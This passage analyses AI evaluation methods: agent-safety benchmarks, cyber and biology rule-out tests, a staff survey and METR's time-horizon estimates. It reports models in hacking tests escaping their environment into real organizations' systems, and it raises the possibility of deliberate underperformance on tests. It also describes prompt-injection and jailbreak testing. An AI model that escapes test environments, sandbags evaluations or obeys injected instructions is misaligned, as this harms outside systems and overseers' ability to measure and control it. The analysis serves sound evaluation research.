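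Ai2 notes that the traits an analysis finds depend on which benchmarks it includes. Six of the 16 were reasoning tests, so a reasoning trait was likely to appear. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no reasoning tests, so they could not have found that trait. All 100 models also date from March 2025 or earlier. The plain average score was slightly better than BenchMIRT at predicting which models would score higher on hidden questions, which suggests that BenchMIRT is mainly useful for showing what a benchmark measures.

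### Three agent benchmarks, three rankings

Wang and colleagues ran three agent-safety benchmarks on the same 18 models to test whether one benchmark could replace another. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests resistance to hidden instructions, and AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks to carry out. The table shows four models' scores and their ranks among the 18. Higher scores mean safer models.

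| Model | R-Judge (safe records labelled correctly) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (joint 6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.80 (5th) | 0.34 (16th) | 0.35 (15th) |

The models' scores vary widely on all three benchmarks, so a check for zero-variance items would find few problems. But a buyer who relied on AgentHarm alone would choose Llama 3.1 8B, which followed most of InjecAgent's hidden instructions and labelled nearly every harmless record unsafe. Its AgentHarm score may also reflect a lack of ability, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

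Wang and colleagues stress that the benchmarks test different behaviours, so their disagreement does not make any of them invalid. The scores come from one run per model, and InjecAgent's scores leave out unusable replies, which made up more than 60% of one model's replies.

The choice of metric can change what the same items measure. The share of safe records that a model labels correctly had a correlation of only 0.16 with its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Balanced accuracy, which averages the results on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71. R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

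F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

With 52.7% of the records unsafe, the program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Those five models distinguished safe records from unsafe ones to some extent, which the program does not do at all.

Small groups of models can also produce misleading correlations. With their first seven models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off between recognizing harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. With all 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

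Li and colleagues also found no overall agreement between the rankings from four agent benchmarks, but their result is weaker evidence. Their main calculation leaves out Llama 4 Maverick, which had no AgentHarm score. This leaves InjecAgent's ranking with ten tied models and Grok 4.20, which differs from them by a single case. A benchmark with so little variance can hardly agree with any other. The AgentDojo results also need checking. Li and colleagues report that every AgentDojo attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet none of InjecAgent's attacks, which work in a similar way, succeeded against those models. They argue that the AgentDojo results are genuine because they are consistent across its simulated workplaces, but a scoring error that affected all the workplaces would also produce consistent results.

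Wang and colleagues' jailbreak test shows more directly how a ceiling can hide agreement. They sent 50 forbidden requests to 22 models inside a well-known role-play prompt, and 11 of the models refused every request. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found a correlation of 0.50 between these results and AgentHarm's. When they averaged the results over three jailbreak prompts, no model remained at the ceiling and the correlation rose to 0.72. The 95% interval for the second correlation is 0.17 to 0.97, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues do not treat the correlation as evidence that either one measures safety in general.

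## Cybersecurity and biology tests used to rule out dangerous capabilities

A low score on a test of dangerous skills is reassuring, since a model that cannot break into a poorly protected practice server will not be much help to a criminal who wants to break into a bank. Anthropic uses what it calls rule-out tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. It first defines a capability that would call for stronger safeguards, then sets tasks that any model with that capability should manage. Anthropic concludes that a model lacks the capability if it fails these tasks, but a pass means only that the test can no longer rule the capability out. The company uses harder rule-in tests to show that a model does have the capability, but its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision based on all the evidence.

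### Why the tasks must sit near the danger threshold

Failing a test is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the test's tasks are easier than the dangerous act. A model that fails the hardest puzzle in an international hacking competition might still be able to break into a bank, because the bank may be an easier target. Breaking into a practice server is little evidence that a model is dangerous, since many students can do the same.

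After a model fails a task, the odds that it is dangerous equal the previous odds times the probability that a dangerous model would fail, divided by the probability that a harmless model would fail. Suppose that today's average model has an ability of θ = 0 and that models are dangerous from θ = 2 upward. The table compares a harmless model at θ = 1 with a dangerous one at θ = 3, on tasks with a discrimination of 1.5.

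| Difficulty of the task | Harmless model passes | Dangerous model passes | Odds of danger after a fail | Odds of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0, the average model's level | 82% | 99% | divided by 17 | multiplied by 1.2 |
| b = 2, the danger threshold | 18% | 82% | divided by 4.5 | multiplied by 4.5 |
| b = 6, far above the threshold | 0.06% | 1% | almost unchanged | multiplied by 20 |

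Failing the easiest task is the most reassuring result in the table, but the harmless model does so only 18% of the time. When it passes, the tester learns almost nothing. The harmless model fails the task at the threshold much more often, 82% of the time. Averaged over passes and fails, that task shifts the log-odds towards the model being harmless 2.7 times as far as the easiest task does, and about a hundred times as far as the hardest. The tasks that best rank today's models therefore make a good rule-out test only if those models are near the threshold.

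The tasks must also require something that the dangerous act requires, and the model must try to complete them. Anthropic therefore runs many of these tests on versions of its models without the training that makes them refuse, gives them tools, and keeps the best score from any version.

### Cybench, from 17.5% to 100%

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 hacking challenges from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. In each challenge, competitors exploit a flaw in software to obtain a secret string, the flag. The paper measures difficulty by first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in the competition. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. First solve time does not depend on which models take the test, unlike difficulty estimated with IRT, and it exists even for challenges that every model fails.

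Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of eight models tested in 2024, solved 7 of the 40 challenges (17.5%), with one attempt of up to 15 steps at each. The worst, Llama 3 70B, solved two. No model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team longer than 11 minutes, so the longer challenges did not distinguish between the models.

Zhang and colleagues split each challenge into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw, to get more information about models that scored so low. Scores on these questions ranged from 8% to 47%, compared with 5% to 17.5% on whole challenges. OpenAI's o1-preview, which tied for third place on whole challenges, came first on the smaller questions. Partial credit can therefore separate models that fail the full task, but answering guided questions is not quite the same skill as solving a challenge without guidance.

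Cybench was a reasonable rule-out test at that point. Even with guidance, models failed nearly all the challenges that take a good team an hour or two, and these are presumably easier than a serious attack on a well-defended network. Their failure on the 25-hour challenge added almost no evidence, for the same reason as in the last row of the table above.

Scores then rose quickly. The later figures are average success rates per attempt, from Anthropic's own tests.

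| Model | Challenges | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 40 | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 100% |

Part of the rise since 2024 may come from better tools, since Anthropic used its own setup. But the differences between Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 must come largely from challenges that no model had solved in 2024. If Zhang and colleagues had deleted every zero-variance item at the start, they would have removed the part of the benchmark that was most useful in 2025.

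The last row of the table, for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is not a clear improvement on the row above it. The figure comes from *Section 3*, an online transcription of the cybersecurity chapter of the model's system card. *Section 3* also gives scores of 100% for Opus 4.6 and 89% for Opus 4.5, both higher than in Opus 4.6's own card. Dropping two challenges cannot explain the increase. Opus 4.5's earlier score of 79% on 37 challenges amounts to about 29 successes, and 29 out of 35 is only 83%, so Anthropic must have changed something else about the test as well. On the later version, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both score 100%, so Cybench cannot separate them.

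Anthropic also counts a challenge as solved if a model succeeds in any of 30 attempts, and by that measure Opus 4.6 scored about 100%. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)³⁰

A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30, so counting any success as a pass makes it look almost the same as a model that always succeeds. This generous count makes sense for ruling out a capability, because a criminal can try many times, and a model that fails 30 times in a row probably succeeds on less than 10% of attempts. A developer that wants both to compare models and to rule out dangers should report this count and the success rate per attempt.

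### CyberGym and the tests that followed

Anthropic wrote in Opus 4.6's system card that the model had saturated all of the company's current cybersecurity tests, and that the company could no longer use current benchmarks to track progress. Opus 4.6 had saturated Cybench, but the list of saturated tests also included CyberGym, on which it scored only 66%.

CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, has 1,507 tasks based on real flaws in 188 open-source projects, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *CyberGym Benchmark*. In each task, the agent must produce an input that crashes the unpatched program. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that two months after Anthropic's statement, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. With this many tasks, that gap is more than ten standard errors if the tasks are independent. Tasks from the same project are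 probably similar, but even after a large correction for that, the gap would be far too large to be chance. CyberGym therefore showed a difference between two models that Cybench could not tell apart. About 250 tasks remained unsolved, so it may separate a few more models before it also saturates.

ExploitGym has a more demanding task, in which the agent starts with an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reports that the best results as of July 2026 were 157 of the 898 tasks solved by Mythos Preview and 120 by GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview's score of 17.5% is the same as the best initial score on Cybench two years earlier. But ExploitGym has far more tasks, so the gap of four percentage points between its top two models is 2.4 standard errors, whereas on Cybench's 40 tasks it would have been fewer than two tasks.

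Scores on newer tests can be harder to compare across companies. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a page about one of its latest models, reports results on CyScenarioBench and notes that each laboratory's scores come from different tasks. Two companies' scores may therefore differ because their tasks do.

Even a hard benchmark cannot rule out a capability that nobody has defined. Anthropic has no formal threshold for cybersecurity. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the company postponed setting one in an earlier version of its policy and then dropped the category. OpenAI has a threshold, and in April 2026 it classified GPT-5.5 as "High" capability and added safeguards. The same month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview triggered no formal threshold despite doing better on a similar test, although the company restricted access to it.

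Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold for all companies, based on a simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI has used to test models. A model would cross the threshold if it completed all 32 steps of the attack even once within a set budget. This places a single, very demanding item at the proposed threshold. In ten attempts each, Opus 4.6 completed the attack zero times, GPT-5.5 twice and Mythos Preview six times.

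Under this rule, both newer models would need stronger safeguards, regardless of which is better. The results don't clearly show which is better, because two equally capable models with eight successes between them would differ by at least this much about one time in six. The zero for Opus 4.6 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts still has a 6% chance of failing ten in a row. To rule out a capability with any confidence, testers need either more attempts or a threshold that a model reaches before it can complete the whole attack.

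These tests are also quickly becoming too easy. The Decoder reports that a new Claude Mythos model was the first to complete all of AISI's attack simulations. AISI also estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can reliably complete, but its estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are very uncertain because both models have saturated its tasks.

Tests near the danger threshold can be dangerous to run. Siddik reviews two reports from July 2026. In one, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, Anthropic found three cases in which models working on a third party's hacking challenge reached real organizations' systems. The models' prompt described the environment as an offline simulation, but the environment had internet access. Harmless puzzles like those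 in Cybench carry less of this risk but also give less information about current models.

### Biology tests that still rank models but no longer rule anything out

Developers of biology tests face the same problem, with less evidence about the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous. Anterola and colleagues assessed the main tests that companies use to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

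| Test | What it measures | Saturated in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form biothreat questions | Knowledge useful for planning | Yes |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Nearly |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, in questions with images | No |
| TroubleshootingBench | Practical laboratory knowledge | No (new) |
| Sequence-to-function test | Analysis and design of biological sequences | No |

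A test can stop being useful for ruling out a capability before it is saturated. On the hardest version of the Virology Capabilities Test, experts average 22.1%, which Anthropic uses as its threshold for a notable result. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, and Anthropic reports 57.4% for Mythos Preview. The test separates the two models well and leaves room for higher scores, but both models are far above the threshold, so neither result is evidence that a model lacks the capability. Anterola and colleagues agree that a high score on this test can no longer serve as a trigger, because leading models already score that high.

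The sequence test works better. Anthropic compared models with 57 people from the top of the US job market for this kind of work, using unpublished data that no model could have seen in training. It set two marks, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score. Mythos Preview passed the lower mark but missed the higher one. Having a higher mark keeps the test useful after models have passed the lower one. A rule-out test has to measure a skill that the dangerous capability requires, and Anthropic regards this skill as necessary, though not sufficient, for designing new biological threats.

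SecureBio and its partners built *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), in which agents use biology software to perform three practical tasks. Every model tested beat the median human expert on all three. On each of the two tasks that draw on well-documented methods, at least one model got a perfect score. Scores were lowest on the third task, which has no published method. The experts averaged only 20% to 33%, with at most five hours per task and no AI assistance, so beating them does not show that a model has reached a dangerous level.

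Refusals make some of these scores hard to use. Three recent models refused every attempt at the third task, and Opus 4.6's perfect score on another task excludes the more than half of its attempts that it refused. A refusal shows how a model behaves with its safeguards in place, but not what it could do if someone got around them. A developer who counted refusals as failures would rule out a capability that the model might have.

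What the tests measure is also lopsided. Anterola and colleagues model an attack as a chain of stages, and the chance of completing it is the product of the chances at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

The saturated tests mostly concern the early, informational stages. If a later, hands-on stage succeeds only 1% of the time, the whole chain succeeds at most 1% of the time, however well a model answers planning questions. New planning questions would therefore add little, even if they were hard enough to tell every model apart. Anterola and colleagues want tests of the practical stages, and found no unsaturated, widely accepted test that covers the full chain. They also say that a difficult stage may have several workarounds and that laboratory automation is lowering practical barriers, so the limit set by hands-on stages may not last.

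### How "ruled out" became "less clear"

Anthropic's conclusions about biology changed gradually as its tests stopped working. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so it applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI later took a similar precaution with GPT-5, though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its threshold.

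Anthropic still judged that Opus 4.6 fell short of a higher threshold, which then concerned help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. But it called this conclusion "less clear" than it would like, as it had for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 was its first model to pass the lower mark on all six tasks in a computational biology set, and the company wrote that its automated tests for the higher threshold were largely saturated. It relied instead on experts who probed the model and on trials in which people used it.

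In one trial, biologists with doctorates wrote detailed laboratory plans with a model's help. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the plan fail. The table gives the average number of critical failures, so a lower number means the model was more useful.

| Model assisting the participants | Average critical failures | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | 2 |
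| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 3 |

Opus 4.6 seems to have been less useful than its predecessor, but its participants had one day less, and each group was small. Anterola and colleagues also suggest that a model may deliberately underperform if it recognizes a test. Human trials leave more room for higher scores than question sets do, but a trial with about ten people per group can separate models only when the differences are large.

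Anthropic also changed its threshold for an important warning sign, which was originally an average below 4.5 failures, to 1.8 in Opus 4.6's card. It said the new threshold better reflects the obstacles people would meet when carrying out a plan in a real laboratory. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have been a warning sign under the original threshold, but it is well above the new one.

This argument has some merit. If the 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, about one plan in 180 would be free of critical failures at an average of 4.5 failures per plan, compared with about one in seven at an average of 1.8. The new threshold is therefore closer to the point where plans start to work. But the old one gave an earlier warning, and a developer unsure where the danger begins has good reason to keep some margin. Anthropic changed the threshold before any model had passed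 it, which makes the change easier to defend than if it had come with Mythos Preview's results.

By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a new version of its safety policy, which requires an overall assessment of risk, and said it would put less emphasis on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out". It now wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower biology threshold. It believed Mythos Preview was below the higher threshold, mainly because experts had found the model weak at original work and at telling good plans from bad.

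### A survey of sixteen staff

The shift from tests to judgement was greatest for research automation. Anthropic had set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. A score below 0.6 on a set of research tasks was meant to rule out this ability, but Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. In another test, Opus 4.6 sped up a piece of code 190-fold with Anthropic's standard tools and 427-fold with experimental ones. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up takes an expert about 40 hours, and the model passed that level only with the experimental tools.

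The speed-up task can still rank models after it has stopped being able to rule out dangerous capabilities, because a speed-up has no fixed maximum. Mythos Preview later reached 399-fold with the standard tools. But the scores are noisy because each is a model's best result from repeated attempts. Opus 4.5, for example, reached 252-fold, more than its successor.

With most of these tests saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff for its decision on Opus 4.6. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result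 as none out of 16.

Anthropic asked staff because, it argued, measuring a model's effect on real research could be more efficient, and eventually more accurate, than building another fixed set of tasks. Staff see a model handle week-long projects with unclear goals, which Anthropic's tests did not cover. They said that Opus 4.6 lacked taste, struggled to revise plans when given new information and lost track of large codebases. Anthropic invited a broader mix of staff than in earlier surveys, which had focused on the heaviest users. It also reviewed internal use of the model and found many real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Anthropic admitted that the case was weaker than for any earlier model, and it published a report on sabotage risks, as its policy would require for a model past the threshold.

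METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that relied on this survey. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. METR also found that one of the five staff members had never directly answered the question after the follow-up, so the correct result was 15 noes and one missing answer.

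A more serious objection is that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant any probability below 50%, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance, they would all have chosen it. A unanimous "unlikely" therefore shows only that every estimate was below 50%, just as an item that every model passes shows only that they can all handle that level of difficulty. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

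METR also thought that the survey might have encouraged low answers. The survey's title and introduction said that Anthropic would use it to decide on the threshold, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but it did not see the follow-up conversations. It doubts that people can judge accurately how much AI affects their work, based on its own experiments on developers' productivity. It considered the small sample a lesser problem, although even 16 clear "no" answers from a random sample would be compatible with about 17% of staff thinking otherwise.

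METR's objection to the threshold itself would remain even with a better survey. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously without full automation. Showing that a model cannot replace an entry-level researcher would therefore not rule out the danger. Using this threshold is the same mistake as setting a task that is harder than the dangerous act.

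METR's own confidence came mainly from evidence outside the report, namely its measurements of how long a task models can complete and the fact that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated a risky field of science. Evidence from public use can help check a release decision afterward, but it arrives too late to inform that decision. METR's independence was also limited because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it made no redactions.

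For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied more on evidence of whether AI progress was speeding up and on reports from its staff. It described the first as noisy and backward-looking and the second as inherently subjective. Anterola and colleagues also propose a threshold for automated research based on the rate of progress. Measuring that rate still requires tasks that the newest models sometimes fail.

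## METR's task suite and the shortage of long tasks

METR based its confidence about Opus 4.6 partly on the time horizon, a measure it introduced in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 12 hours.

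The suite behind these estimates, version 1.1, has 228 tasks, of which 66 are very short software tasks, 157 come from a collection called HCAST and five are AI research tasks from RE-Bench. Some take a person a few seconds. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours. The longest tasks take about 30 hours, and Lee's example is fixing the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip.

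METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. Typically about four people try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so times of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded. For those tasks, a researcher or outside expert estimates the length.

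Each model attempts each task six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the model's results:

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which for Opus 4.6 is only about 70 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one. Opus 4.6's curve would give a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that figure reflects the shape of the curve more than the model's ability.

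### Human time as a substitute for estimated difficulty

METR's formula is the two-parameter IRT model, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But IRT estimates difficulty from the models' responses, while METR sets it in advance by timing people, so even a task that every model fails has a definite difficulty. An unsolved 30-hour task would be deleted from an IRT fit because its scores have no variance, but METR's fit uses it as evidence that a model's horizon is probably not far above 30 hours. METR also fits each model separately, so adding a stronger model doesn't change the older models' horizons.

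However, the time a task takes people may be a poor guide to how hard it is for models. Lalor and colleagues found only a weak to moderate match between human and machine difficulty on language tasks. The match is better on METR's software tasks but still far from exact. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so it should have had roughly even odds of passing each task that takes a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. Instead, it always passed about a third of these tasks, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. An IRT fit would have given those tasks different difficulties.

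Repeated attempts at a task therefore add less information than independent attempts would, so running a model eight times on one long task is a poor substitute for running it on eight long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that a model's results on a task would be unanimous about 60% of the time if attempts were independent, but the actual figure was 83%.

METR also gives each model its own slope but assumes that all tasks discriminate equally well for that model. In a March 2026 analysis for METR, Alexander Barry tried a single slope for all models, which turns the method into a Rasch model with known difficulties. This version predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than every other version he tried, including METR's usual one.

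### Why the estimate loosens at the top

Suppose a suite has 53 tasks, with ten each at 15 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour, 2 hours and 4 hours, two at 8 hours and one at 16 hours. Suppose also that, for every model, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2.7. Because all models share this slope, a model's estimated horizon depends only on how many tasks it passes.

| Tasks passed, out of 53 | Estimated 50% horizon |
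|---|---|
| 25 | 59 minutes |
| 26 | 64 minutes |
| 49 | 12 hours |
| 50 | 16 hours |
| 51 | 22 hours |
| 52 | 38 hours |
| 53 | no upper limit |

One more pass raises the estimate by about 8% in the middle of the range but by a third or more near the top, where going from 51 passes to 52 adds 16 hours. A model that passes every task has no finite estimate, for the same reason that an item every model passes has no measurable difficulty.

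A Fisher information calculation leads to the same conclusion. For a model with a horizon of 1 hour, dozens of tasks are close enough to that length to be informative, and the 95% interval runs from about 38 to 95 minutes. A model with a horizon of 16 hours is almost certain to succeed at nearly all of the fifty shorter tasks, so they add little information, and its interval runs from 6.7 to 38 hours. The calculation treats the slope as known, but METR has to estimate it too, so METR's actual intervals are wider.

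### Claude Opus 4.6, somewhere between 5 and 66 hours

METR anticipated this problem and released version 1.1 of its task suite in January 2026, because most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the release, says that METR added tasks that take people longer and removed flawed ones. But the progress report, which covers December to February, already describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

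Opus 4.6 came out that February. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software tasks in the suite that would take a person more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and ten some of the time, and it never solved the other five. On METR's fitted curve, the model would still pass a 30-hour task about 37% of the time. The suite therefore had no tasks long enough that the model should nearly always fail them, and such tasks would be needed to lower the upper end of the interval.

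METR computes its intervals by resampling. It draws families of similar tasks at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families and then attempts, and it refits the curve to each draw. Some draws happen to leave out most of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, and the horizon shoots up. Hardly any draw can make the model look bad at the many short tasks it passes. That is why the interval extends to more than five times the estimate on one side and to less than half of it on the other. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. (His 14.5 hours presumably dates from before 3 March, when METR corrected a fitting error that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter.)

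*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for cutting off the top of such intervals on its chart. A commenter under the post, apparently from METR's staff, concedes the shortage of long tasks and describes the model's real horizon as "beyond the ability of METR to accurately measure". The commenter also argues, fairly, that differences between models can be significant even when their intervals overlap, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite. All models take the same tasks, so a lucky selection tends to raise every model's horizon together. I expect this to hold less well at the very top, where two models may differ on only a handful of tasks.

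Barry used Opus 4.6 to test how much the estimate depends on the analysis.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 h |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as passed | 9 h |
| Use one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only private tasks and correct for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

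In the second row, the model's record improves but its horizon falls by three hours, because of the shape of the logistic curve. A steep curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so even a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve also falls more slowly for long tasks, and there are no tasks beyond 30 hours to correct it. Failures on tasks that take a few minutes can therefore raise the estimate of how well a model does on tasks that take a day.

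The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Every figure in the table falls inside METR's interval but below the headline estimate of 12 hours. Considering only the curve and the choice of tasks, that estimate was therefore more likely too high than too low.

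In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current suite. A month later METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper bound on its abilities, so it relied instead on the earlier trend and some information from Anthropic to judge the model.

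### How wrong the human times might be

Barry also compared different people's times on the same task. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's estimated true length. Averaging four successful attempts reduces that factor to about 1.6. Estimates made without a successful attempt were less accurate, with 80% within a factor of four. A task listed at 30 hours based only on an expert's estimate might well take 10 hours or 100.

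The longest tasks matter most for measuring the newest models, but their lengths are also the ones METR most often has to estimate. These lengths are probably too high on average, because a task is more likely to end up among the longest if its length was overestimated. (Items picked for high estimated discrimination tend to discriminate less well than expected for the same reason.) Barry's correction for this bias lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon by 36%, though he could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

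METR averages only the times from successful human attempts, but people who gave up would presumably have needed longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times throughout the calculation widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

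The doubling time of the best models' horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. This is because an error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon, so the time between doublings stays the same.

This protection disappears if the error grows with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger professionals may have taken the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert. METR's public data is not enough to tell whether this happened. If recorded times grew only as the 0.9th power of the true ones, a measured doubling time of 4 months would really be 3.6 months.

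A stable doubling time in past data is also weak evidence about next year. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the version 1.1 data with a Bayesian form of IRT. All four fitted the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

### Two minutes, thirty minutes and the same difficulty

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested a more basic assumption, using the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. METR's formula implies that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data. Their fullest version is a type of IRT model in which every task has its own difficulty and human time only predicts that difficulty. The AI models' results can therefore show that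 a task is easier or harder than its length suggests.

Difficulty for the models rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range. But it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small improvement in ability can raise a model's time horizon from 2 minutes to 30, which is almost four doublings on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian write that moving from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

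They checked their curves by holding out whole families of tasks and predicting the results on them. Their predictions did better than those from a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where METR's straight line fits worst. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same estimates, so the flat stretch does not explain the wide interval for Opus 4.6. It mainly affects the estimates for models from the GPT-4 era.

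Nguyen and Fithian also computed each model's plain IRT ability, with no conversion into minutes, and rescaled it to fit METR's chart. The chart matched these abilities almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than it matched their own improved time horizons. METR's numbers therefore seem to rank and space the models well by ability. It is doubtful, though, that a model with a 10-minute horizon literally passes half of all 10-minute tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that new flat or steep stretches may appear beyond 30 hours, where no one has data. They assumed the human times were sound, so their analysis does not address the errors that Barry and ErnestScribbler studied.

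### What longer tasks cost

Adding longer tasks would make the estimates more precise, but timing people on them is expensive. In the invented suite above, ten tasks of 32 hours and ten of 64 hours would narrow the interval for the 16-hour model from 6.7–38 hours to about 9–29 hours. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. At four attempts per task, timing those twenty tasks would take up to 3,840 hours of work and cost up to $192,000 at that minimum rate. Timing ten one-hour tasks the same way would cost $2,000. A single attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and a failed attempt doesn't give METR a usable time. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to attempt such a task.

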